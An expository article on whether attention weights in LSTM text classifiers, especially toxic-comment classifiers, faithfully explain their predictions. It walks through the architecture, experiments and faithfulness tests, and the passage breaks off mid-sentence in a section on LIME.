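# Attention weights as explanations of LSTM text classifiers

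## How an LSTM with attention classifies a text

A text classifier sorts texts into a fixed set of classes, such as toxic and non-toxic online comments. One design that became popular in the second half of the 2010s has two main parts. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) turns the words of a text into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), one for each word position. An attention layer then gives each position a weight, and the classifier computes its prediction from the weighted sum of the vectors. The weights for a text are never negative and sum to one, so they are easy to draw as a heatmap, with darker shading for words with larger weights.

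Developers often present these heatmaps as the reason for a prediction. Researchers have disagreed since 2019 about whether the weights can be interpreted this way. The transformer, a newer kind of network that needs no LSTM, has become the usual choice for classifying text, but people still build LSTM classifiers with attention and use the weights to explain predictions.

### From words to hidden states

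To classify the comment "you are a fool" as toxic or non-toxic, a model first looks up each word in a table that holds a word vector for every word in the vocabulary. Training sets the numbers in the table. Oktarian, Luthfi and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Game Review Sentiment Classification on Steam Platform with Attention-Based BiLSTM*, used a table of 20,000 words with 128 numbers each. At this point "fool" has the same vector in every comment, whether it is an insult or part of "April fool".

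The LSTM supplies the context. It goes through the positions in order and keeps a memory, itself a vector, which changes at every word:

new memory = forget gate × old memory + input gate × candidate

hidden state = output gate × tanh(new memory)

The multiplications go entry by entry. The candidate is the new information that comes in with the current word. A gate is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of each entry passes through, from almost nothing near 0 to almost everything near 1. Small trained layers compute the gates and the candidate from the current word vector and the previous hidden state. The function tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. Because the forget gate can stay close to 1, some information about the first word can last to the end of a long text. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the LSTM in 1997 to retain information over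 such long sequences.

The gates also make an LSTM's internal workings hard to explain, because an early word's influence passes through a product of gates at every later position. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) is largely about this difficulty. It adapts layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to these gates and memories. LRP passes a class score backwards through a network until it is divided among the input words. Reading attention weights is far less work because the model has already computed them.

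Most classifiers of this kind use a bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM). One LSTM reads from the first word to the last, and another reads from the last to the first. The hidden state h_i joins their two outputs at position i end to end. In the example, h_3 belongs to the word "a". The forward LSTM produces half of it from "you are a", and the backward LSTM produces the other half from "fool" and then "a". So h_3 can carry information about "fool", although a heatmap would show the attention weight of h_3 on "a".

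### From hidden states to a class

The attention layer reduces each hidden state to a single number, the attention score:

u_i = v·tanh(W h_i + b)

W is a matrix, a rectangular table of trained numbers, that turns h_i into another vector. Adding the trained vector b shifts the result, and tanh then acts on each entry separately. The dot product of the resulting vector and the trained vector v is a single number, found by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. W, b and v are the same at every position and for every text.

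The softmax function converts the scores into attention weights:

α_i = exp(u_i) / Σ_j exp(u_j)

Here exp(u_i) is the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power u_i. That is always a positive number, and dividing by the sum over all positions j makes the weights add up to one. The weighted sum of the hidden states is the document vector, Σ_i α_i h_i, a single vector that stands for the whole text. From it the last layer computes a class score for each class c:

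z_c = w_c·Σ_i α_i h_i + b_c

Each class c has its own vector w_c and number b_c, which training also sets. A second softmax, over the classes, turns the class scores into probabilities, and the model predicts the class with the highest probability.

Some invented numbers show the steps at work. Let each hidden state have two entries instead of a few hundred.

| i | Word | Hidden state h_i | Score u_i | exp(u_i) | Weight α_i |
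|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | you | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.07 |
| 2 | are | (0.1, 0.3) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| 3 | a | (0.0, 0.2) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| 4 | fool | (0.9, −0.4) | 3 | 20.09 | 0.85 |

The document vector is about (0.78, −0.31), close to the hidden state of "fool". Suppose the class "toxic" has w_c = (3, −1) and b_c = −0.5, and the class "non-toxic" has w_c = (−2, 1) and b_c = 0.5. The class scores are then 2.15 and −1.37, which give a 97% probability that the comment is toxic. With equal weights of 0.25, the document vector would be (0.30, 0.05) and the probability only 60%. That drop is weak evidence that the classifier needs attention, because a network trained with equal weights throughout would have learned different hidden states and could well be about as accurate.

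Training adjusts all these numbers together, from the word vectors to b_c, to raise the probability of the correct class. Each training text is labeled only with its correct class, with no marking of the important words. The training objective has no term for how well the attention weights explain the classification.

### Where the design came from

Attention began in machine translation. Earlier neural translators encoded the whole source sentence in one fixed-length vector, and their quality fell as sentences grew longer. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) instead kept one vector per source word and computed a new weighted sum of these vectors for each word of the translation. Each source position's weight came from a score based on its hidden state and the current state of the decoder, the part of the network that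 produces the translation. The score formula adds these two inputs inside a tanh, so the method is called additive attention. On English-to-French translation, with training sentences of up to 50 words, the BLEU score (a measure of overlap with a human translation) rose from 17.82 to 26.75.

The weights also looked sensible. When the network translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", it put the most weight on "Area" for "zone", then on "Economic" for "économique" and "European" for "européenne". Bahdanau and colleagues already described the weights as reflecting the importance of the source positions. However, their network computed a separate set of weights for each output word, so each set concerned only that word.

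A classifier has no partial translation to put into the formula, as *Deep Learning for User Comment Moderation* (Pavlopoulos, Malakasiotis and Androutsopoulos, 2017) points out. *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2016) uses a trained vector instead, the v in the formula above. The paper compares this vector to a fixed query, "what is the informative word", which is the same for every text. Its network uses gated recurrent units, which are similar to LSTMs but simpler, and applies attention first to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences in the document. Many LSTM classifiers adopted the word-level attention.

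Attention improved accuracy slightly. Yang and colleagues also trained the same two-level network with plain averages in place of the attention weights, and that version already achieved most of the improvement over older models. Attention beat averaging on all six of their datasets, by margins such as 68.2% against 67.0% on Yelp restaurant reviews from 2013 and 75.8% against 75.2% on sorting Yahoo questions by topic.

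### How the weights came to be read as reasons

Yang and colleagues wrote that attention gives insight into which words and sentences contribute to the decision, and they offered two kinds of evidence. Their heatmaps of Yelp reviews had dark shading on words like "delicious" and "terrible". They also plotted the weights of the word "good" separately for each star rating. These weights were mostly low in one-star reviews and increased with the rating, while the weights of "bad" fell as the rating rose. This is decent evidence that the weights respond to context, but it does not establish that a heavily weighted word caused the prediction.

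Others made the same claim about other material. Pavlopoulos and colleagues trained a system on about 1.45 million reader comments from a Greek sports portal and held that its attention layer detects the words that most affect whether a comment is accepted or rejected. Pavlopoulos et al. (2017), in *Deeper Attention to Abusive User Content Moderation*, added that the layer highlights suspicious words "for free", because nobody has to highlight words in the training data. *"Attention" for Detecting Unreliable News in the Information Age* (2017) uses the weights to distinguish its method from black boxes. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, collected more examples, including a 2016 paper by Li and colleagues that called attention "an important way to explain the workings of neural models". Jain and Wallace admitted that one of them had made such a claim himself. As far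 as they knew, nobody had formally tested the claim.

Attention weights are appealing as explanations for several reasons. The document vector is a weighted sum, so a position with a weight of 0.85 seems to supply 85% of the text's meaning. The model computes the weights as part of its prediction, rather than a separate program computing them afterwards. People who look at heatmaps of the weights also mostly find the words they would have picked themselves.

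Some researchers still treat attention weights as explanations of a model's decisions. Oktarian and colleagues, in a student project on reviews from the game shop Steam, found high weights on "stunning" and "crashes" and concluded that the heatmaps "confirmed the model's interpretability". Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026) went further in *NLP-Based Review for Toxic Comment Detection Tailored to the Chinese Cyberspace*. They trained a BiLSTM with attention and drew a heatmap of one comment, which complains about remarks with a "holier-than-thou aura". Most of the weight fell on the words for "holier-than-thou" and "aura", some on "uncomfortable" and hardly any on the grammatical words. They inferred that the model decides much as a human would, and recommended adding such heatmaps to moderators' screens.

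In *An Explainable DistilBERT–BiLSTM–Attention Framework for Binary and Multi-Class Hate Speech Detection*, Zia and Malik (2026) put a BiLSTM and an attention layer on top of a small transformer. Their classifier has attention weights, but they explain its predictions with LIME, which removes words from a text at random and fits a simple model to the changes in the prediction.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

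Ren and colleagues checked whether the heatmap agrees with human judgment, which is different from whether it agrees with the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on this distinction in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. According to *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), an explanation can be plausible whether or not it is faithful, and whether or not the model was right.

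An explanation can be useful without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. People would soon learn to trust the predictions with highlighted content words, and they would make better decisions with the system than without it. Yet the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model works. User studies therefore cannot establish faithfulness. Asking people whether a heatmap looks right cannot establish it either, because if they knew how the model reached its prediction, they would not need the explanation.

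Whether useful highlights also need to be faithful depends on what people do with them. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst outcome. A moderator who tells a user why a comment was removed is in a similar position, with less at stake. Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against trusting a model because its design is supposed to make it interpretable, and attention is one of their examples. Such a claim needs the same tests as any other. Every explanation simplifies, so a determined critic can always find a case where it fails. For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg would rather measure how faithful a method is for a given model and task than demand perfection.

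### Labels, classes and two open questions

A text's attention weights can differ between labels, but for any one label they are the same whichever class is being explained. A label is a property the classifier checks for, such as "toxic" or "insult", and the predicted class is its output for that label, such as toxic or non-toxic. *Explaining Offensive Language Detection* (Risch, Ruff and Krestel, 2020) describes a classifier with six labels, a shared LSTM and a separate attention layer for each label. "You are a fool" can therefore get different weights for "toxic" and "insult", but it has only one set for "toxic", which has to serve as the explanation for either output. Similarly, the weight of "good" in the Yelp reviews differs from review to review because the hidden states differ, but each review has one set of weights for all five ratings.

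Risch and colleagues saw two weaknesses in attention as an explanation. The weights are the same whichever class is being explained, and in their results the weights typically marked a few words and left all the others close to zero.

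## The toxic-comment experiment behind the claim

Both criticisms come from one experiment on toxic comments, in which attention was one of several explanation methods. Risch, Ruff and Krestel (2020) reported it in *Offensive Language Detection Explained* at a workshop in May, and their July journal article gave the same scores with a longer discussion. They had content moderation in mind. Platforms that remove a comment often tell the user why, if only with a stock sentence like "Removed. Please refrain from insults." A classifier that outputs only a class gives moderators no reason to pass on.

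### Comments and classifiers

The data are about 220,000 comments from English Wikipedia discussion pages that Google Jigsaw had released for a public competition. A comment can have any of six labels: toxic, severe toxic, obscene, threat, insult and identity hate. Any comment with one of the other five labels is also labeled toxic. Just under 10% of the comments are toxic, and 0.3% are threats.

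Risch and colleagues trained four classifiers. The simplest, naive Bayes, uses how often each word occurs in toxic and non-toxic training comments. A support vector machine (SVM) learns one number for each word and adds up the numbers for the words in a comment, giving more weight to words that are rare elsewhere. Both ignore word order and reduce words to their stems, so "killed" becomes "kill". The other two are LSTMs with hidden states of 50 numbers. The plain LSTM computes its class scores from the last hidden state alone, while the attention LSTM uses the word-level attention of Yang and colleagues.

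For the label "toxic", the attention LSTM had the best F1 score, 76.43, against 74.42 for the plain LSTM, 73.60 for the SVM and 66.75 for naive Bayes. (F1 combines the share of flagged comments that are toxic with the share of toxic comments that the classifier flags; 100 is perfect.) The attention LSTM also did better than the plain LSTM on threats and identity hate, but worse on the other three labels, including insults, where it scored 67.40 against 70.88. The explanations were evaluated only for "toxic", the most frequent label.

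### Scoring the words

Every explanation in the experiment is a list of scores, one per word. For naive Bayes, the score is the probability that a comment containing the word is toxic. For the attention LSTM, it is the attention weight. The SVM and the plain LSTM have no built-in scores, so Risch and colleagues applied LRP and LIME to each.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which deletes random words from copies of a text and fits a linear model to the classifier's class probabilities for those copies. A word's relevance is its coefficient in the linear model.

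LIME doesn't need access to a classifier's internals, but it has to run the classifier on many altered copies of each comment. This made it up to 40 times slower than LRP, which needs a single backward pass. Both methods can give a word a negative score, meaning that the word counts as evidence against the class, whereas attention weights and naive Bayes probabilities cannot be negative.

### The "ignorant fool" heatmap

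One of the example comments is "Nobody got killed. Please tell me why you are an ignorant fool?" The attention LSTM put most of its weight on "ignorant" and "fool", a little on "killed" and almost none on anything else. Naive Bayes and the SVM marked "killed" as strongly toxic, because stemming had removed the difference between "killed" and "kill". LRP and LIME gave "please" a negative score.

Risch and colleagues found attention generally meaningful for toxic comments and thought that the attention heatmap matched the explanation a human would give, which is a judgment of plausibility. The journal article uses a longer version of the comment. For that version, the LRP heatmap of the plain LSTM was much like the attention heatmap but also marked "you".

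Attention did worse on non-toxic comments, where it often highlighted punctuation. The weights must add up to one even when a comment contains nothing toxic, so some position always looks important. LRP and LIME scores have no fixed total, and they were much smaller overall for non-toxic comments. A moderator would learn little from dark shading on a full stop, even if the hidden state there carried information about the words before it.

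Only the plain LSTM correctly classified the comment "she looks like a horse" as toxic. None of the comment's words is offensive alone, so no list of word scores explains the insult well, whichever method produces it.

### Deleting the highest-scoring words

Heatmaps of a few comments are weak evidence, so Risch and colleagues also used two numerical tests. Arras, Horn and colleagues had developed both in *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (2016) for classifiers that sort newsgroup posts by topic.

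The word deletion test uses the toxic comments that a classifier correctly labels as toxic. The explanation method ranks the words in each comment, and the experimenters delete them one at a time from the top, checking after each deletion whether the classifier still predicts toxic. If the ranking is good, the prediction should change early. For every classifier, including the attention LSTM, four deletions were enough to change the prediction to non-toxic for more than 80% of the comments.

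This is a success for attention. Pavlopoulos and colleagues give a median length of 39 words for a similar set of Wikipedia comments. Four words picked at random from a comment of that length would include any particular word only about one time in ten. Risch and colleagues did not run random deletion as a comparison, as Arras and colleagues did, but it seems very unlikely that it would have come close to 80%.

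The test is much less useful for ranking the methods. Toxicity often depends on one or two swear words, which all of the methods tend to find. The SVM's explanations looked best on the curves, but Risch and colleagues warned against this reading. Each classifier was tested on the comments it had recognized as toxic, and the LSTMs' sets included harder ones whose toxicity depends on context. Deleting a few words is less likely to make such a comment harmless. Restricting the test to comments that all the classifiers recognized would have left a small set of easy cases. Arras and colleagues had already cautioned that deletion results are not comparable between models, since a missing word can affect each model differently.

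Risch and colleagues pointed out that LIME also had an advantage because it computes its own scores by deleting words. The test left out non-toxic comments, where the attention heatmaps had looked misleading.

More generally, a text with words missing is unlike the texts a classifier was trained on. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) exploits this difference. Its method detects whether a text is full or shortened and treats the two differently, which sharply raises deletion-based scores while accuracy stays almost the same. Nobody manipulated the toxic-comment experiment this way, but a classifier's output on a shortened comment is still only indirect evidence of how it processed the full one.

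### The explanatory power index

The second test produced the numbers that count most heavily against attention. Arras and colleagues designed the explanatory power index to compare different models, which the deletion test cannot do. For the LSTMs it works as follows:

1. The explanation method scores every word in a comment.
2. Each word's vector is multiplied by the word's score, and the results are added up. The sum is the comment's summary vector.
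3. The comments are split at random into two parts. Each comment in one part gets the class that is most common among the k comments in the other part with the most similar summary vectors.
4. The accuracy is averaged over ten random splits, and the index is the average for the best value of k.

The idea is that good scores emphasize the words that matter, so comments of the same class end up close together. Risch and colleagues used all the toxic comments in their test set and an equal number of non-toxic ones, about 4,300 in total, so guessing would score 50. In step 3, they counted an answer as correct if it matched the model's own prediction, whether or not that prediction was right. This was meant to keep the index separate from the classifier's accuracy.

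| Classifier | F1 for "toxic" | Word scores | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 66.75 | Word probabilities | 82.29 |
| SVM | 73.60 | None (word frequencies only) | 87.59 |
| SVM | 73.60 | LRP | 93.38 |
| SVM | 73.60 | LIME | 93.14 |
| Plain LSTM | 74.42 | None (unweighted word vectors) | 84.74 |
| Plain LSTM | 74.42 | LRP | 99.67 |
| Plain LSTM | 74.42 | LIME | 99.48 |
| Attention LSTM | 76.43 | Attention weights | 92.04 |

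Attention scored about 7 points higher than the unweighted word vectors and nearly 8 points lower than LRP. Risch and colleagues concluded that attention "cannot provide competitive explanations". This did not surprise them, since attention was not designed for that purpose. They thought a modification, such as a hybrid of attention and LRP, might help.

The gap between LRP and attention may not reflect the quality of the explanations. This is an inference from how the index works, and Risch and colleagues did not test it. Suppose a method gave every word a score of 1 when the model predicts toxic and −1 when it predicts non-toxic. These scores would contain no information about which words mattered. Yet the summary vector of a toxic comment would be the sum of its word vectors, and that of a non-toxic comment would be the negative of such a sum. Sums of word vectors from English texts tend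 to point in similar directions because the same common words occur in nearly all of them. The summary vectors of the two classes would therefore point in roughly opposite directions, and the method would probably score close to 100.

LRP and LIME are far better than this, but their scores also depend on the class and can be negative. The version of Arras and colleagues explains the predicted class, so "fool" would usually get a positive score in a comment the model considers toxic and a negative score in one it considers non-toxic. The scores therefore already contain part of the answer that step 3 is supposed to find. Attention weights are never negative and have the same total for every comment, so they can improve the index only by picking out different words.

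*Don't be fooled* (2023) shows something similar for another kind of test. When a method such as LIME explains the true class of an input, the few features it selects can predict that class better than the complete input does, because the selection itself leaks the class. Methods whose scores do not depend on a class do not leak it on average. The index uses predicted classes instead of true ones, but the same kind of leak seems possible.

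The SVM results count somewhat against this suspicion. LRP and LIME scores for the SVM can be negative too, and they reached only about 93. But the SVM's summary vectors differ in having a separate entry for each word in the vocabulary, and two short comments may share few words, so a reversed sign could well matter less there. The experiment cannot show how much of the 8-point gap comes from leakage. One way to find out would be to remove the signs from the LRP scores, scale them to sum to one for each comment, and recompute the index.

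### Two methods on two models

The LRP scores came from the plain LSTM, and the attention weights came from the attention LSTM. Neither paper reports LRP or LIME scores for the attention LSTM. The difference between 99.67 and 92.04 could therefore come from the explanation method, the model or both. The unweighted baseline of 84.74 also applies only to the plain LSTM, because the index depends on each model's own predictions. Arras and colleagues had avoided this problem by comparing LRP with another method on the same networks.

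*HateXplain* (2020) compares attention and LIME on a single model. Its dataset contains 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab, most of them classed as hateful, offensive or normal, and the classifiers trained on it include bidirectional LSTMs with and without attention. One measure, comprehensiveness, is how far the probability of the predicted class falls when the five highest-scoring words are deleted. On the attention LSTM, it fell by 0.278 for words ranked by attention weights and by 0.308 for words ranked by LIME. LIME did slightly better, but again both LIME and the test rely on deleting words, which may favor LIME.

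In the same results, LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.421 on the LSTM without attention, which differs by 0.113 from its score on the model with attention. This difference between models is almost four times the difference between LIME and attention on a single model. The numbers come from another dataset and use another measure, so they do not correct the toxic-comment results, but they make it risky to credit the whole gap there to LRP.

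### How few words is too few?

The claim that attention marks only a few words is based on looking at heatmaps. Risch and colleagues did not count, for example, how many words make up 90% of the weight in a typical comment. They reported that LRP and LIME on the plain LSTM also gave high scores to a few words and scores near zero to most. They called those sparse explanations desirable, since a small set of words usually explains why a comment is toxic. In the longer "ignorant fool" comment, the visible difference between attention and LRP was the score for the word "you".

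Sparsity also varies with the explanation method when the model stays the same. *Beyond Accuracy* (Dhara and Sheth, 2026) applied two methods to one toxicity classifier, a RoBERTa transformer. SHAP, which estimates each word's contribution to the prediction by including and leaving out words, concentrated the scores on a few explicit insults. Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each word along a path from a blank input to the real one, spread the scores over many more words. This comparison also relied on looking at examples, but it suggests that a sparse heatmap alone does not show how many words a model used.

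Two later studies checked whether attention misses words that people consider toxic. In *GHOST at SemEval-2021 Task 5*, Pluciński and Klimczak (2021) trained an LSTM with attention to classify whole comments, then used the words with high weights to predict the toxic passages. These predictions had an F1 score of 0.497 against the passages marked by human annotators. SHAP on a transformer scored 0.599 and missed considerably fewer of the marked words. Pluciński and Klimczak suggest that one very toxic word may take up much of the attention, which is enough to classify the comment but leaves little for the other toxic words. This supports the complaint that attention highlights too few words, although here too the two methods explained different models.

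The other study, *From the Detection of Toxic Spans in Online Discussions to the Analysis* (Pavlopoulos, Laugier and colleagues, 2022), is more favorable to attention. It used a bidirectional LSTM with attention in much the same way, on a dataset that overlaps with the one in the 2021 study. The attention weights reached an F1 score of 57.7 out of 100, close to the 58.9 of a bidirectional LSTM trained directly on the marked passages. Those passages are short, about seven characters on average, and few posts have several, so weights that pick out one or two words are close to what the task requires. Both studies measure agreement with people, so neither can establish how many words the classifiers relied on.

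### Two classes, six labels

The other criticism, that attention weights do not depend on the predicted class, follows from the design of the network and needs no experiment. Risch and colleagues saw a practical drawback in this. LRP and LIME can show a moderator which words support a class that the model did not predict, such as which words in an accepted comment came closest to getting it removed, but attention weights cannot. They compared attention to filtering out stop words, the very common words like "the" that carry little meaning, because the weights separate relevant words from irrelevant ones without indicating which class the relevant ones support.

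Each label had its own attention layer, so the criticism does not apply to differences between labels. How much the weights actually differed is unknown, because the evaluation covered only "toxic".

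## Why the weights do not depend on the predicted class

An attention classifier computes its attention weights before it computes any class score. It computes them from the hidden states and from W, b and v, none of which is specific to a class. Removing the last layer after training, with all its vectors w_c, would therefore not change the heatmap.

### Dividing the class score among the positions

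The class score is z_c = w_c·Σ_i α_i h_i + b_c. The dot product of w_c with a weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the dot products, so the score also has this form:

z_c = b_c + Σ_i α_i (w_c·h_i)

The class evidence at position i is w_c·h_i, which is positive if the hidden state counts for class c and negative if it counts against it. Multiplying this evidence by the attention weight α_i gives the position's contribution. The contributions and b_c add up exactly to the class score. In this sum, w_c and b_c depend on the class, but α_i does not.

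In the "you are a fool" example, the hidden state of "fool" has an evidence value of 3.1 for "toxic" and −2.2 for "non-toxic". Its attention weight is 0.85 for both classes, so it contributes 2.62 to the "toxic" score and −1.86 to the "non-toxic" score, and the difference comes entirely from the class vectors.

Sun and Lu (2020), in *Understanding Attention for Text Classification*, divide the score of a two-class model in the same way. Oktarian and colleagues' Steam review classifier also has one set of weights and two class scores. Some classifiers have a nonlinear layer between the document vector and the class scores. Their scores can't be divided exactly into contributions, but the weights are still computed before the class scores and are the same for every class.

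With several classes, evidence for one class is meaningful only relative to another. Adding the same vector to every w_c would shift all the class scores equally without changing the probabilities. The evidence from h_i for class c over class k is therefore the difference (w_c − w_k)·h_i. A model with two classes needs only one score, for example for "positive", and predicts "negative" whenever that score is below zero.

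### A mixed review

Take a film review that consists of the words "dull plot, superb acting". The numbers are invented, and b_c is zero.

| Word | Attention score | Attention weight | Evidence for "positive" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dull | 2 | 0.44 | −3 | −1.32 |
| plot | 0 | 0.06 | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| superb | 2 | 0.44 | 2 | 0.88 |
| acting | 0 | 0.06 | 0.5 | 0.03 |

The contributions add up to −0.38, which corresponds to a 41% probability of "positive", so the model narrowly predicts "negative". A heatmap of the weights shades "dull" and "superb" equally dark, although "dull" is the reason for the prediction and "superb" nearly prevented it.

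Now suppose the last layer had learned to give "superb" an evidence of 4 instead of 2. The score would be 0.50, the probability 62% and the prediction "positive". The attention weights would not change, so the same heatmap would have to explain both predictions.

### Class and sign are separate matters

The heatmap in this example does not change with the class, and it cannot mark a word as counting against a class. An explanation can have either limitation without the other. A common gradient-based score measures how sensitive a chosen class score is to each word but keeps only the magnitude, so it depends on the class but is never negative. In a two-class model, a single set of signed scores is enough for both classes, because evidence for one is evidence against the other.

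Attention weights are all positive because they come from a softmax. The attention scores can be negative, but a negative score only makes the weight small and does not mean that the word counts against any class. *Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018) points out that attention does not show which class a word is important for.

The weights are still related to the classes. Words strongly associated with one class or another often get high weights, like the shaded words "stunning" and "crashes" in the Steam reviews, because of the way these networks learn.

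### Why training favors words associated with a class

Let y be 1 for a review whose correct label is "positive" and −1 for "negative". Let e_i be the evidence for "positive" at position i, and z the score of the review, again with b_c at zero. During training, the pressure on the attention score u_i is:

y × β × α_i × (e_i − z)

Here β is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong class. Training raises u_i when the result is positive, which happens at positions with more evidence than the weighted average, z, in a positive review and at positions with less in a negative review.

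If the correct label of the mixed review is "negative", the pressure is 0.47 on "dull", −0.43 on "superb" and −0.02 on each of the other words. Training on this review therefore lowers the attention score of "superb". But "superb" occurs mostly in positive reviews, where the same formula usually raises its score, and "dull" gets its increases mainly from negative reviews. After many reviews, both words have high attention scores.

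Sun and Lu analysed this in a simplified classifier without an LSTM, where word vectors go straight into the attention layer. A word's attention score is the dot product of its vector with a trained vector, divided by a constant λ. They then trained these classifiers on film reviews and newsgroup posts. They counted a word as positive if it occurred more than five times in positive texts and more than three times as often in positive texts as in negative ones, and defined negative words likewise. With λ set to 10, positive and negative words generally had higher attention scores than neutral words, which are about equally common in both kinds of text. The additive attention formula gave a similar pattern on one of the film review datasets.

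The pattern is not guaranteed. With λ at 100, positive words in that dataset had lower attention scores than neutral ones. This can happen because the same word vector determines both a word's evidence and its attention score. Training moves the vector of a positive word toward the class vector to increase the word's evidence. If the class vector and the attention vector are not at right angles, this movement also changes the word's attention score, and it changes the scores of negative words in the opposite direction. A large λ makes this side effect dominate. Accuracy was only slightly lower, at 81.2% compared with 82.2%, because a large λ also makes all the weights nearly equal. The model then roughly averages the evidence of all the words, so it doesn't need useful attention. When Sun and Lu added a penalty that kept the class and attention vectors close to right angles, the attention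 scores generally became easier to interpret again, with no significant gain in accuracy.

In this simplified classifier, "superb" has the same attention score in every review. But in an LSTM, the hidden state of "superb" depends on the words around it, so the network can learn to give the word less weight in a mostly negative review. This may be why the weight of "good" rose with the star rating in the Yelp reviews.

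### High weights at both ends of the scale

If training rewards attention to both strongly positive and strongly negative words, a plot of attention against a word's pleasantness should be U-shaped. Wu, Nguyen and Ong (2020) predicted and tested for this shape in *Structured Self-Attention Weights Encode Semantics in Sentiment Analysis*. Their models were six-layer transformers, so they first traced the attention back through the layers to the input words. They then averaged the result for each word and compared it with a lexicon in which volunteers had rated nearly 14,000 English words from 1 (very unpleasant) to 9 (very pleasant).

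They fitted a curve with a squared term, whose coefficient is positive if the curve bends upward at both ends. The coefficient was 0.283 (standard error 0.040) for film reviews with five sentiment classes and 0.242 (standard error 0.039) for transcripts of people telling emotional stories from their lives. Both are far too large to be chance. The fit used rescaled ratings, so the coefficients do not convert directly into attention per rating point. Words with high attention included "painful" and "unsatisfying" in the reviews, and "congratulations" and "comfortable" in the stories.

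Values that are never negative do not necessarily form a U-shape. Wu and colleagues ran the same test on squared gradients, which are also never negative, and found no clear U-shape (p = 0.19 for the reviews and 0.28 for the stories). So the attention was concentrated on emotional words at both the positive and negative ends. However, the tracing method ignores several parts of the transformer, and an average over many texts is weak evidence about any particular heatmap. The result agrees with the analysis of the simplified classifier, but it is only indirect evidence about LSTMs.

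### How often the top word counts against the prediction

A heatmap is most misleading when its darkest word made the predicted class less likely. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this seems to happen. Their test removes the word with the largest score and checks the probability of the class the model had predicted. If the score is positive, the probability should fall. If the probability rises instead, the explanation has failed for that text, which they call a violation.

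In the mixed review, "dull" and "superb" tie for the highest attention weight. Removing "dull" lowers the probability of "negative" from 59% to 16%, and removing "superb" raises it to about 90%, provided the other hidden states stay the same. The heatmap would therefore pass the test only if "dull" were the word removed.

Liu and colleagues ran the test on texts, using LSTMs and convolutional networks with attention, and on questions about pictures, using several other models. They averaged over three ways of removing a word: deleting it, setting its attention weight to zero, and replacing it with a mask symbol. They also multiplied the attention weights by their gradients, which measure how much the prediction changes when a weight changes slightly. For a class score in the network described here, the gradient for α_i is the class evidence w_c·h_i, so multiplying it by α_i gives the contribution.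 The table shows the share of cases with a violation.

| Score for each word or image region | Yelp reviews | News topics | Picture questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Weight × sign of the gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Weight × size of the gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Weight × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

Liu and colleagues attribute the violations mainly to the missing sign, but their results suggest a second cause. Multiplying by the sign leaves the same word at the top and only corrects its direction, which cut violations on Yelp by about half. Multiplying by the size of the gradient worked just as well on Yelp and much better on news topics, where violations fell from 28% to 7%. Since this adds no sign, it must have reduced violations by putting a different word at the top. The word with the largest attention weight therefore often provides little evidence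 for any class, and adding a sign doesn't fix that.

The 31% probably overstates how often the top word opposes the prediction. The test counts any rise in probability, however small. Removing a word also redistributes its weight among the remaining words, so the class score falls only if the removed word had more evidence for the class than the weighted average. A word that mildly supports the prediction can therefore fail the test if the other words support it more strongly. But the same test produced both the 31% and the 2%, and the difference is too large for these effects alone to explain.

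The usual deletion measures can miss the problem. Liu and colleagues compared explanations with and without violations on a transformer that answers questions about images, and found that both kinds scored nearly the same on measures such as comprehensiveness. These measures remove many inputs, so one misleading top-ranked word has little effect on the total score.

### Is it enough to know the prediction?

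A defender of heatmaps could reply that people always see them alongside the prediction, so a moderator who sees the label "toxic" and dark shading on "fool" knows whether "fool" counted for or against that label.

This reply is right for many texts. If every heavily weighted word supports the predicted class, signs add no information. Toxic comments are often like this, because one or two insults decide the prediction. Even on Yelp, the top word passed the violation test in 69% of cases.

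The heatmap does not show whether a text is one of the easy ones. In the mixed review, people can tell that "superb" counted for "positive" only because they know English and assume that the model treats the word as they would. Suppose a classifier had wrongly learned that "please" is a sign of toxicity, perhaps because many rude demands in its training data began with it. Dark shading on "please" would look the same whether the model counted the word for or against "toxic", and most people would guess wrong. Finding such mistakes is one of the main reasons to explain a model.

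The reply is also weakest for the texts that most need explaining. A moderator has little use for an explanation of an obvious insult, but may well want one for a borderline comment, where the evidence is likely to be mixed. Liu and colleagues give the example of a Yelp review that contains both "good service" and "horrible garbage". The model predicted a negative rating, and attention could only mark both phrases as if they counted in the same direction.

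With more than two classes, it is even harder to infer a highlighted word's effect from the prediction. If a model predicts three stars, the word may have raised the prediction from two stars or lowered it from four.

### How gradients and LIME bring the class back in

Methods that start from a class score include w_c automatically. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) gives formulas that show how, for a transformer reduced to one attention layer followed by a linear last layer. The model may have several sets of attention weights, called heads, but the formulas are simplest with one.

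In the version of LIME that they analyze, a placeholder for unknown words takes the place of each deleted word. For long texts without repeated words, they proved that a word's LIME score is approximately:

1.5 × (contribution of the word − contribution of the placeholder at the same position)

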